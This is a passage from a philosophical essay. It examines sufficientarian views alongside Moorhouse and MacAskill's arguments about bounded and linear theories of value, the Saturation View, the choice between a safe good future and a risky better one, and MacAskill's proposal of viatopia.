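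The scale works only for moral views that meet certain conditions. One is continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Lexical priority for people below the threshold violates this condition. Suppose the threshold is 100, and everyone could be at 300, 150 or 50. If avoiding expected shortfalls always comes first, any chance of 50, however small, makes a gamble worse than a guarantee of 150. Without that chance, the gamble is a guarantee of 300, which is better than 150. No gamble is exactly as good as 150, so a sufficientarian of this kind can't say what fraction of the best future's value common-sense utopia has. Sufficientarians who weigh having enough against other aims can use the scale.

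### What a good future could still lack

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, which were often not obvious even to the victims. They think something similar is true today, despite greater wealth. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. People with other values see other catastrophes, such as 70 million abortions a year, the loss of species, or the decline of religious faith.

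Common-sense utopia excludes the most familiar evils, but Moorhouse and MacAskill list many ways in which it could still go wrong:

- Population: a hundred billion people may be far too few if every happy life adds value. On a critical-level view, a huge number of happy but very short digital lives could be worse than nothing.
- Digital minds: people might own them as software and leave them much worse off than they could be. If digital minds could vote, however, they might soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.
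- Space: whoever gets there first might take almost everything. Equal shares could leave resources with people who waste them, and a permanent nature reserve would leave most planets without anyone to enjoy them.
- Variety: future people might all live nearly identical lives, each excellent on its own.
- Forbidden goods: a broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

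The inhabitants might never notice such flaws. Nobody in a small society misses the people who were never born.

However, each item on the list is a flaw only on some moral views. A utilitarian need not mind if digital minds outvote humans, and someone who cares only that people live as they choose, an outlook Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", can ignore most of the list. The list shows that no future will satisfy everyone, which should worry anyone unsure which view is right, but it does not show that any particular view makes a mostly-great future hard to reach.

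They also suspect that common-sense utopia seems close to ideal because people overrate whatever is just within reach. Once people got used to living there, they would see much to improve. Frankfurt's contented person could agree that things could be better and still have no active interest in improving them.

### Five factors multiplied together

A single flaw could remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Forethought's toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If four factors are at 0.95 and one is at 0.03, their average is 0.77, but the future's value is about 0.02.

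The average value in this model is about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible value, a mostly-great future needs half that, or 0.24. The essay's formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which would be about 0.64 here. We can compare the 0.24 target with two floors that a sufficientarian might set.

| Test | Share of futures that pass |
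|---|---|
| The value is at least half of 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Every factor is at least 0.1 | 59% |
| Every factor is at least 0.5 | 3% |

About 59% of futures clear the lower floor, since each of the five factors has a 90% chance of doing so (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But the futures that clear it have an average value of 0.05, about a tenth of the best feasible value, and only about one in forty of them is mostly-great. Futures that clear the higher floor average 0.24, about half of the best feasible value, but they are almost as rare as mostly-great ones. In this model, then, how hard sufficiency is to reach depends on where the floor is.

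The model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no factor can be negative. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, held online in April 2026, Moorhouse said the series left them out to keep its argument focused, not because they were very unlikely.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five always rose and fell together, the average value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures would be mostly-great, even though the best feasible value would rise to almost 1. Something like this could happen if greater wealth and knowledge helped people improve all five factors together.

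The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the comments on the 2025 summary that futures of this kind are the ones to protect. He reasoned that if value depends on many fragile factors, we will get most of them wrong whatever we do. We might raise a future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible, a tenfold improvement but still almost nothing. It would be far better to prevent a permanent, capricious dictatorship in a world that would otherwise get things right. MacAskill replied that this is correct if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five. Like a sufficientarian, Shulman would start by preventing the worst failures, but his reason is that some worlds will then come close to the best.

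### Linear views

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't rely on a list of possible mistakes. They sort moral views by how value grows with resources, and ask which views are easygoing and which are fussy. To separate this question from whether people will aim at the best future, they assume that people try no harder to bring it about than they do today. A view is fussy if, on this assumption, mostly-great futures are very unlikely (below 1%, say). The assumption matters because people may hit even a narrow target if they aim at it. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

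On a linear view, ten times the resources, used equally well, produce ten times the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. A common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve far less.

A linear view also requires people to put resources to the right use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses produce far more value than almost any others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

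This evidence is weak, and MacAskill has since become more cautious about a stronger version of the claim. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends staying agnostic about whether the best uses are more than a thousand times as efficient as almost all other likely ones. It warns against inferring which uses are likely from the range of possible ones. For example, almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors still makes cars. It also cites research suggesting that sensations grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which would make extreme experiences less exceptional.

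Such doubts could strengthen the case for a civilisation that spans the universe and uses its resources fairly well, but not for common-sense utopia, because its small size alone gives it a tiny score on any linear view.

### An upper limit on value

Many people will find it absurd that a wonderful future could be worth so little. One response is to adopt a bounded view, on which value approaches a limit. For illustration, let common-sense utopia contain one unit of good, and let *x* units have the value

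*f*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *x*)

Common-sense utopia then has a value of 0.5, and no amount of good can bring the value above 1. (MacAskill has since made the case for a different kind of limit, on which, according to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, welfare stops adding value once enough similar lives exist.)

The view's implications depend on what the limit applies to. It most naturally applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations. If humanity were alone, a second unit of good would add only a third as much value as the first. But if aliens had already produced 1,000 units, humanity's second unit would add 99.8% as much as its first. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice the view is linear, and therefore fussy. Applying the limit to the whole universe also makes the value of what we do depend on how well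 distant aliens are doing, which seems irrelevant.

We could instead apply the limit to the difference humanity makes. Common-sense utopia could then be close to the limit whatever happens elsewhere. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a view of this kind can favour an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and we must choose between two policies:

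- Policy A adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20.
- Policy B adds 21 units if the aliens produced nothing and 1 unit if they produced 10, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11.

Policy B is better for the universe, since an equal chance of 11 or 21 is better than an equal chance of 10 or 20. But humanity's own contribution has an average value of 0.73 under B and 0.91 under A, so a view that applies the limit to humanity's contribution favours A.

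This is a serious objection to the view as a theory of what is good for the universe, but it may not trouble someone who cares about how well humanity does with what it has.

### Counting goods and bads separately or together

Even if we set this objection aside, we still have to decide how to count bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two methods. We could apply the limit to the goods and the bads separately and then add the results, or subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the limit to what remains. Suppose a unit of bad cancels a unit of good, and the function treats bads symmetrically, so one unit of bad alone has a value of −0.5.

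| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of good (common-sense utopia) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 units of good | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 units of good and 1 of bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10²² units, of which 1 is bad | Just under 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| A million units of bad, and a million and one of good | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

In the fourth future, civilisation has spread to all of the roughly 10²² stars that humanity could reach, and it uses one star's worth of its resources, or one part in 10²², for harm. The same share of the world's present wealth would be about four millionths of a cent. When goods and bads are counted separately, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so the future falls just short of being mostly-great.

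This happens because both curves are steepest at the start. The first happy star system adds half of the maximum value, so the first miserable one subtracts just as much, and the remaining happy systems add almost nothing. If common-sense utopia were worth more, one miserable system would subtract more. At 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would leave the fourth future with a value of only 0.2.

Bads make up a tiny share of the future in this example, but a star's worth of them could mean a hundred billion miserable people, and a moral view isn't flawed for treating this as a great loss. The stranger implication is that 10²² happy star systems are worth only about twice as much as one.

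The result is harsher if bads have no limit. Suppose each miserable star system always subtracts 0.5 from the future's value. Two of them would cancel out any number of happy ones, and three would make the future worse than extinction. But giving bads a limit has its own problem. In a world that already has 1,000 units of bad, adding a million more would lower its value by about 0.001, while adding a hundredth of a unit of good would raise it by about 0.01. Under the separate method, we should do both, which seems clearly wrong.

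The joint method avoids the sensitivity to small amounts of bad and can be easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objection to it is what they call scale-tipping, which the last row of the table illustrates. A million miserable star systems and a million happy ones cancel out, so the future is no better than extinction. Adding one more happy system raises the future's value to 0.5, the same as common-sense utopia. It is hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much.

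They add that the joint method may favour extinction if bads have no limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that if common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit, then a future that filled every reachable star system with misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of such a future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

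OscarD, a commenter on the 2025 summary, proposed avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. When there are already countless happy and miserable galaxies, another happy one barely changes either factor. MacAskill agreed that this works, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this type. But MacAskill said that the view must still apply only to the difference humanity makes, and that it would probably favour extinction too.

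OscarD also raised a good objection to the separate method, because it isn't clear whether we should count moments, whole lives or galaxies. A happy life with one bad toothache contains no bads if we count lives, but one if we count moments. If we count moments, a hundred billion toothaches might spoil common-sense utopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be correct. Their argument is persuasive against someone who wants one formula for every possible future, but each alternative also has an implication that is hard to accept. Linear views imply that a tiny chance of something vast is worth more than common-sense utopia. Someone who finds this as implausible as scale-tipping has no clear reason to give up the easygoing view first.

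A person could also divide their confidence among several views. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. If each view gets a third of the weight, the average is about 0.53, just enough for a mostly-great future. But this average is right only if the stakes are equal on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the stakes are higher on the unbounded view, which would lower the combined value.

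### Where sufficiency fits

Sufficientarian views fall into several of these categories. The critical-level rule from the previous section, with a weight of 50 for shortfalls, is linear in the number of people. Ten times as many people at 300 are worth ten times as much, so the view is fussy about size. Casal's duty to leave enough for enough others is bounded because its population target is fixed.

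The shift thesis alone does not limit how much value a future can have. If each unit above the threshold counts a fiftieth as much as a unit below it, the total can still grow without bound. Value would be bounded only if the weight of further gains fell towards zero fast enough and the value of adding more people were also limited.

The simplest way to set a limit on how good a future can be is to make sufficiency pass-or-fail. A future has a value of 1 if everyone in it has enough and 0 otherwise, and extinction also gets 0. This is an extreme bounded view, since nothing beyond everyone having enough adds any value. It has to apply only to the future that humanity goes on to make. Many people have already lived and died without enough, so if it applied to the whole universe, the value would be 0 whatever we did.

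On this view, common-sense utopia is exactly as good as the best feasible future. But the description simply stipulates that everyone in it is wonderfully happy. Suppose instead that each of the hundred billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling below the threshold, through a rare illness or an accident. We should then expect about 100 people to lack enough. If these risks are independent, the probability that nobody falls short is

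(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ *e*⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

For even a 50% chance that everyone has enough, each person's risk of not having enough would have to be about one in 144 billion. The strict version is therefore extremely fussy. Like the separate method, it lets a tiny amount of deprivation spoil the whole future, but it is cruder because it counts a future as equally bad whether one person, 100 people or a hundred billion lack enough.

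A sufficientarian could instead allow a small rate of failure. If the view permits up to one person in a million to lack enough, a population of a hundred billion passes with as many as 100,000 people below the line. If only about 100 people are expected to fall below it, the population is almost certain to pass. This version is easygoing, at least about futures that resemble common-sense utopia.

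The rate is hard to justify. One in a thousand would allow 100 million people to lack enough, and at one in a billion, common-sense utopia would fail about half the time. The rate also doesn't reflect how badly off these people are, and a future can pass because of a change that helps none of them. If 100,001 people in a population of a hundred billion lack enough, the future fails, but it would pass if a million happy people were added.

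One way to defend a particular rate is to ask what risks people could reasonably accept. Everyone in common-sense utopia might prefer a one-in-a-billion risk of falling short to the restrictions that would remove it. This defense works best when everyone faces a similar risk and benefits from taking it. It doesn't justify the rate to someone who was born with an incurable disease and never had the same prospects as everyone else.

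A sufficientarian could also drop the pass mark and let value fall gradually as more people lack enough, or as they fall further short of it. This avoids the sudden change from 1 to 0. But the sufficientarian would have to say how much each shortfall counts, and how a shortfall compares with the value of a good life. These are the same choices that make the separate and joint methods so different.

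### Acceptable and near-best

A sufficientarian can also use the pass mark only to test whether a future is acceptable, not to measure its value. They can then call common-sense utopia fully acceptable and agree that it has a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

Moorhouse accepts something like this. In the 2026 discussion he said that even in a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value, the joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could far exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far. He warned that people who hear that fraction might wrongly imagine something barren.

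The way the scale works supports the distinction, because a future's score depends on how good the best feasible future is and so can change even if nothing in that future does. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that around the 1920s, astronomers realised humanity could affect a part of the universe more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this cut the score of common-sense utopia by a factor of more than a billion. Yet it gave nobody in that future a reason to complain about their life, and it would be odd if a future that was acceptable in 1910 had become unacceptable by 1930.

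The reply has a limit, because an option can be good enough despite a better alternative only if something weighs against the better one, as in the custody case. If humanity could turn common-sense utopia into something much better without loss or risk to anyone, the fact that common-sense utopia is already acceptable would be no reason to refuse.

Another participant in the 2026 discussion asked why people should aim at a narrow target that they will probably miss, when they could steadily improve society and settle for a very good result. Moorhouse replied that he hopes both aims will mostly require the same actions, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, and that the action with the highest expected value need not be the right one. A sufficientarian can agree with both points, but it is harder to accept both when the only way to reach a much better future is to risk a good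 one.

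## A safe good future or a gamble on a far better one: the weight of gains above the threshold

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice between a safe option and a risky one. They made up the probabilities to show how differently moral views rank the two.

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
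| Risky option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

We can treat eutopia as the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia is again the future of a hundred billion free and happy people.

### The chance of an acceptable future

Suppose a future is acceptable if there are people in it and almost all of them have enough. Eutopia and common-sense utopia are then acceptable, while extinction and dystopia are not. The safe option has a 95% chance of an acceptable future and the risky option has a 70% chance, so a sufficientarian who ranks options by this chance should choose the safe one. These chances would be the same even if eutopia were a million times better than common-sense utopia.

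The shortfall rule also favours the safe option, but only because the risky one could lead to dystopia. Under this rule, guaranteed extinction would be just as good as the safe option.

The result also depends on where we set the pass mark. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that most events that permanently fix civilisation's course would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. On a view that gives common-sense utopia a tiny fraction of the best feasible value, a permanent common-sense utopia would fall below that 10% mark. The safe option would then have only a 5% chance of an OK outcome, compared with 70% for the risky one. A sufficientarian can reject this pass mark because it is based on how a future compares with the best alternative, rather than on how well off the people in it are.

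### How much better eutopia would have to be

To count how good the passing futures are, let extinction be worth 0, common-sense utopia 1, eutopia 1 + *w* and dystopia −*d*. The expected values are:

- Safe option: 0.05(1 + *w*) + 0.9 = 0.95 + 0.05*w*
- Risky option: 0.7(1 + *w*) − 0.1*d* = 0.7 + 0.7*w* − 0.1*d*

The risky option is better only if 0.65*w* is greater than 0.25 + 0.1*d*. The 0.65 is the extra chance of eutopia, and the 0.25 is the chance of a good future that we give up to get it. If dystopia is no worse than extinction, *w* must exceed about 0.38. If dystopia is as bad as common-sense utopia is good, *w* must exceed about 0.54.

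These are modest numbers. When *w* is 0.54, common-sense utopia has 65% of eutopia's value, which makes it a mostly-great future. At 60% it would still be mostly-great, but *w* would be 0.67 and the risky option would be better when *d* is 1.

We can't tell from common intuitions about gambles whether *w* is this large. Someone who prefers a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of eutopia and a 90% chance of extinction must think *w* is below 9. *Beyond Existential Risk* appeals to a weaker intuition, that no future could be good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of reaching it, which implies only that *w* is below 999. Someone could hold either intuition and still choose the risky option.

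Moorhouse and MacAskill give illustrative values for three utilitarian views. We can convert them to the scale used here by treating dystopia as the worst feasible future.

| View | *w* | *d* | *w* needed for the risky option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no bounds | 9,999 | 10,000 | 1,539 | Risky |
| Bounded above and below | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.58 | Safe |
| Bounded above only | 0.25 | 12,500 | 1,923 | Safe |

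On both bounded views, common-sense utopia has 80% of the best feasible value, so *w* is only 0.25. The safe option would therefore be better even if dystopia were no worse than extinction. But the 80% is an assumption about where the bound lies, and *w* could be much larger with a higher bound.

### Averaging the views

Someone who gives each of the three views a one-third chance of being right needs a common scale to compare them. One method sets the value of extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. The average value of the worst future is then about −3,334, almost entirely because of the view with no lower bound. The safe option is worth 0.53 and the risky option about −333.

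A second method compares the views in pairs. On both the unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound, ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, so we can assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. The two bounded views have the same upper limit, so we can assume that the best future is equally good on both. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others. With the values above, the risky option averages about 1,667 and the safe option about 167.

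A third method gives every view the same spread of values across possible futures. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the options then look about equally good, with the safe one slightly ahead.

They find the first method implausible. If we learned that humanity could reach a billion times more of the universe, the best future would become far better on the unbounded view, but the method would still give it a value of 1. So common-sense utopia would count for almost nothing on that view, and choices among futures of ordinary size would depend almost entirely on the bounded views. They find the second and third methods more plausible and think both give the unbounded view more influence over how much eutopia matters.

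However, they also mention a reply. A supporter of the unbounded view who didn't yet know what the universe is like would most want influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. In a fair bargain, such a person might trade away most of their influence in our world. If so, *w* should be much smaller than the second method implies.

### Choosing safety even if *w* is large

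A person might choose the safe option because they think dystopia is very bad, rather than because they think gains above the threshold matter little. In his introduction to the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill roughly estimates that bads such as suffering should get 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If the worst future is 4 times as bad as the best future is good, the risky option is better only if *w* exceeds 2.6. If the worst future is at least 6.5 times as bad, no value of *w* is large enough, because the extra 10% chance of dystopia cancels out the extra 65% chance of eutopia.

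Attitudes to risk can also matter. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* describes a good of which each unit adds the same utility. Most people would think it permissible to take 30 units for certain rather than a 50% chance of 100, even though the gamble has an expected value of 50 units.

Risk-sensitive decision theories allow this preference. A simple one takes the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. On this theory, the gamble is worth 25 units, so the certain 30 is better. For our two options, the theory raises the *w* needed for the risky one to be better from 0.38 to about 0.85 if *d* is 0, and from 0.54 to about 1.24 if *d* is 1.

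A sufficientarian who relies on either of these arguments is giving a reason for caution, and someone who thinks having enough has no special importance could give the same reason.

### What could make *w* small

In this choice, to claim that gains above the threshold have little moral weight is to claim that *w* is small. The shift thesis doesn't determine whether *w* is small, since it requires only that the marginal weight of our reasons change abruptly at the threshold.

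Suppose that a welfare level of 100 is enough, and that everyone is at 300 in common-sense utopia and at 3,000 in eutopia. Suppose also that every unit of welfare in a life adds to a future's value, but units below 100 count for more. We can then work out *w* for different weights, first with equal populations and then with a thousand times as many people in eutopia.

| Weight of a unit below 100 | Weight of a unit above 100 | *w* with equal populations | *w* with 1,000 times as many people |
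|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9,999 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.52 | 1,518 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.26 | 1,264 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 999 |

The last three rows include a shift. With equal populations, a weight of 50 puts *w* between the two levels needed for the risky option, so the choice depends on how bad dystopia is. A weight of 100 makes the safe option better no matter how mild dystopia is.

But these weights hardly reduce *w* if eutopia has a much larger population. Even if welfare above 100 counts for nothing, a eutopia with a thousand times as many people who have enough is a thousand times as good. So *w* stays large unless we also limit how much additional lives add. Casal's duty to leave enough for enough others sets such a limit with a population target. We could also say that additional lives add less when many similar lives already exist.

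### The Saturation View

MacAskill (2026), in *The Saturation View*, proposes a theory of this second kind, which he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The full draft, also titled *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), starts with two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people live very good lives that differ in almost every respect, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life.

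MacAskill thinks Variety is better. A sufficientarian who cares only about whether people have enough must call the two worlds equally good, and most other theories favour Homogeneity, which has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. Two common principles together imply that Homogeneity is better. The first is that one world is better than another if it has the same people, some are better off and none are worse off. The second is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. The first principle implies that Variety would improve if everyone in it were raised to the level of its best-off person. The second implies that this improved world is exactly as good as Homogeneity. To prefer Variety, we must restrict these principles to worlds with equally varied lives.

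The choice could become practical if digital minds are possible. A civilisation could find the mind that produces the most happiness per unit of resources and then copy that mind as many times as it can.

The theory starts from a map of every possible kind of experience, with similar kinds close together. MacAskill compares it to a colour wheel with lights above it. Each good experience sends current to the lights over its own kind and nearby kinds, in proportion to how good it is. More current makes a light brighter, but by less and less, up to a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness from its good experiences, minus a similar total for its bad ones.

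If *I*(*s*) is the good welfare that reaches kind *s*, and φ converts it to brightness, the positive part is:

*V* = sum of φ(*I*(*s*)) over every kind *s*

MacAskill illustrates this with φ(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) and nine kinds of experience arranged in a three-by-three grid. The kind in the centre has very low welfare, and the other eight can have high welfare. Each experience of these eight kinds spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every adjoining cell, including diagonal ones. An experience at the middle of an edge reaches six cells, and one in a corner reaches four. Suppose a uniform world has only one kind, from the middle of an edge, and a varied world divides the same total welfare equally among the eight.

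| Total welfare | Value of the uniform world | Value of the varied world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| Growing without limit | Approaches 6 | Approaches 9 |

Variety matters a great deal in the large worlds but makes almost no difference in the small ones, where every cell is still dim and each unit adds nearly its full value.

The theory puts an upper limit on total value but doesn't define how much any person needs. MacAskill uses the limit to avoid gambles on tiny chances of enormous value. He also avoids Parfit's repugnant conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the map. In the grid they light only the centre cell, so their total value can't exceed 1, however many there are.

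### Objections to valuing variety

Many readers don't prefer Variety. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum post, argues that we imagine being bored in Homogeneity and forget that its welfare figures already account for any boredom. MacAskill's main reply is that most people, if offered an extremely long life, would prefer many different wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the best one, even with a guarantee that they would never be bored. Lammens doubts that anyone can really imagine this guarantee. He has a point, since nothing in human experience resembles it. But a vast population of identical people is equally hard to imagine, so the intuition in favour of Homogeneity may be no more reliable.

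Elliott Thornley objects that changing Homogeneity into Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In a later post responding to comments, MacAskill accepts this and says the improvement lies in the pattern of value in the world. He adds that the objection would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature apart from their effects on welfare. He also compares Variety to a rich life that contains some less than perfect moments.

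The comparison with a single life is weaker than it looks, because a person who accepts a slightly worse day for a more varied life gets the varied life, while the people in Variety who are worse off than they would be in Homogeneity get nothing in return. MacAskill answers that utilitarians already doubt that the boundaries between people matter much morally, but sufficientarians usually take these boundaries seriously, since they ask whether each person has enough. A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly objects that, on this theory, a person's wellbeing is good for the sake of a diverse collection rather than for that person's sake.

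Tobias Häberli thinks the most serious problem is that the value of one person's experience depends on people who have nothing to do with them. If enough similar people exist elsewhere, a deeply happy new life adds almost nothing. Tarsney himself has made this kind of objection to another theory. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, he, Geruso and Spears criticise a view that sums the average welfare of each generation because it lets the value of a new life depend on other lives that seem irrelevant.

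MacAskill replies that each experience covers only a tiny part of the map and that saturation becomes noticeable only after an enormous number of near-copies, so ancient Egyptians and distant aliens would rarely affect our choices. Häberli answers that the repugnant conclusion also involves enormous numbers. It seems unfair to reject the total view for its implications in such cases but excuse the Saturation View for its own.

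An infinite universe makes the problem worse. One reader points out that every possible kind of experience might already have occurred infinitely often somewhere, in which case nothing we did could make the world better. The Forethought draft suggests using numbers that include infinitesimals, so that another happy experience still adds an infinitely small amount of value and helping someone still counts as an improvement. MacAskill thinks the theory keeps its main advantages, because each world still has an ordinary number as its value and the infinitesimals only break ties. But if every kind of experience has already occurred infinitely often, every choice we face would come down to such a tie-break.

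Suffering is the hardest case for the theory. If bad experiences saturate too, another torture adds very little badness to a world that already contains enough similar torture. One barely good life could then outweigh a vast amount of extra suffering. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers difficulties of this kind the strongest argument against his theory. If suffering instead adds up without limit, a tiny chance of a large enough hell can outweigh a near-certain utopia.

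A commenter called JKM asks whether varied tortures are really worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about this and says we could treat all bad experiences as a single kind. Variety would then make no difference to how bad suffering is, but additional suffering would still eventually add very little badness if the total had a limit.

Lammens also objects that MacAskill has no independent reason to think barely good experiences occupy a small part of the map. Cosmos Institute objects more broadly that he has fitted the whole map to the moral intuitions he wants to keep. MacAskill acknowledges that he chose the structure partly for its results. He also offers an independent argument that some experiences, such as creative insight, can't be only barely good, whereas he sees no reason to think that many kinds exist only in barely good forms. This is plausible, but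 we can't measure the map to check.

### A limit on similar experiences and a limit on welfare in a life

Sufficientarianism and the Saturation View can both make further gains count for less. Under sufficientarianism, the discount depends on how well off the person who would benefit already is, whereas under the Saturation View it depends on how much similar good experience already exists, whoever has it.

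Suppose good welfare is 9 at one point on the map and 1 at another, and we can add one unit at either. On MacAskill's illustrative curve, the extra unit would raise brightness from 0.9 to 0.909 at the first point or from 0.5 to 0.667 at the second, so it would add about 18 times as much value at the second. But a sufficientarian would prefer to add it at the first point if it would be a familiar comfort there for someone who doesn't have enough, and a new pleasure at the second for someone who has plenty.

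MacAskill recognises part of this problem. If whole lives were the basic units, the theory would favour people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off. This is a major reason he prefers to count experiences. Doing so prevents people from getting priority merely for being unusual, but rare pleasures still take priority over common ones once the common ones are close to saturation.

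A commenter called Vitalik raised a similar worry about giving extra resources to one tycoon in a society of people with medium-good lives. MacAskill replies that a higher level of welfare does not by itself make an experience different in kind, so making someone richer increases variety only if it changes what their life is like. If variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement, but he accepts that an unequal society can be better overall because it is more varied.

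The theory puts an upper limit on total value, but *w* can still be large. MacAskill says that the theory makes eutopia a very narrow target. A future full of joyful and diverse human lives could still light only a minority of the map if it had none of the experiences that very different minds could have. If common-sense utopia lit 1% of what eutopia would, *w* would be 99. In the nine-cell grid, a future whose experiences all belonged to one corner kind would have a value below 4, so *w* would be more than 1.25. For *w* to be below 0.54, common-sense utopia would need about two thirds of the value of the fully lit map.

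The upper limit rules out long shots. If common-sense utopia has 1% of the greatest possible value, a guarantee of it is better than any gamble that has less than a 1% chance of something better and otherwise ends in extinction. But the risky option has a 70% chance of eutopia, so the limit doesn't rule it out.

### Viatopia

The choice between the two options assumes that common-sense utopia is permanent. If its people could later reach eutopia, there would be less reason to gamble now. MacAskill has proposed aiming for a future that keeps this possibility open, which he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a society that has not reached its final form but is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like.

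MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dystopian to us now. Protopians, a name from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this gives us no way to decide which to tackle first when many enormous problems arrive together. He thinks a society can prepare for a destination it has not yet chosen, just as a teenager who hasn't chosen a career can still see that a good education will help.

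MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs draws on Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever their other aims. It includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to trade and avoid war, and very low risks of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and organising public debate so that better arguments win over time. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", a stable period of debate about the good life that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted.

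In viatopia, minimum standards are conditions for continuing safely, and a society that meets them has not yet achieved the goal they serve. A sufficientarian, by contrast, may think the most important work is finished once everyone has enough.

We can add viatopia to the earlier choice. Suppose it carries the same 5% risk of extinction as the safe option. If we avoid extinction, viatopia leads to eutopia with probability *q* and otherwise remains as good as common-sense utopia. Its value is 0.95 + 0.95*qw*. It is better than the safe option if *q* is above about 5%, and better than the risky option if *q* is at least 74%, however large *w* is and however bad dystopia is. Someone confident that *q* is at least 74% wouldn't need to decide how much weight to give gains above the threshold.

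This is the best argument for viatopia, because people who disagree about *w* could support the same policy. Viatopia also suits anyone who doubts that we know what the best future looks like. But *q* may be low. A society with every item on MacAskill's list could still reflect badly, or decide it was comfortable enough and stop. By definition a viatopia is on track for a near-best future, so the uncertainty is whether we can recognise or build one.

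MacAskill also doesn't say how to trade abundance against low risk, though both are on his list. He faults protopianism for a similar gap, since it doesn't say whether we should speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He also recommends both keeping many futures possible and making viatopia's institutions hard to overturn, and these two aims may conflict.

Other doubts are practical. One reader of Forethought's newsletter fears there will not be enough public will to slow down and think about what should follow superintelligence. Charbel Raphael likes the idea of viatopia but doubts that any single framework is enough, and would combine it with small local experiments and a budget for urgent problems. He thinks the hardest part is making viatopia a shared culture, because shared values usually come from history rather than design. He does see the UN Charter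 as a partial precedent.

Another reader asks whether society should aim for viatopia "all the way down" and never treat any answer about how to live as final. This would protect people from locking in a mistake, but it might also lead them to keep putting off changes they have good reason to make permanent, such as a ban on slavery.

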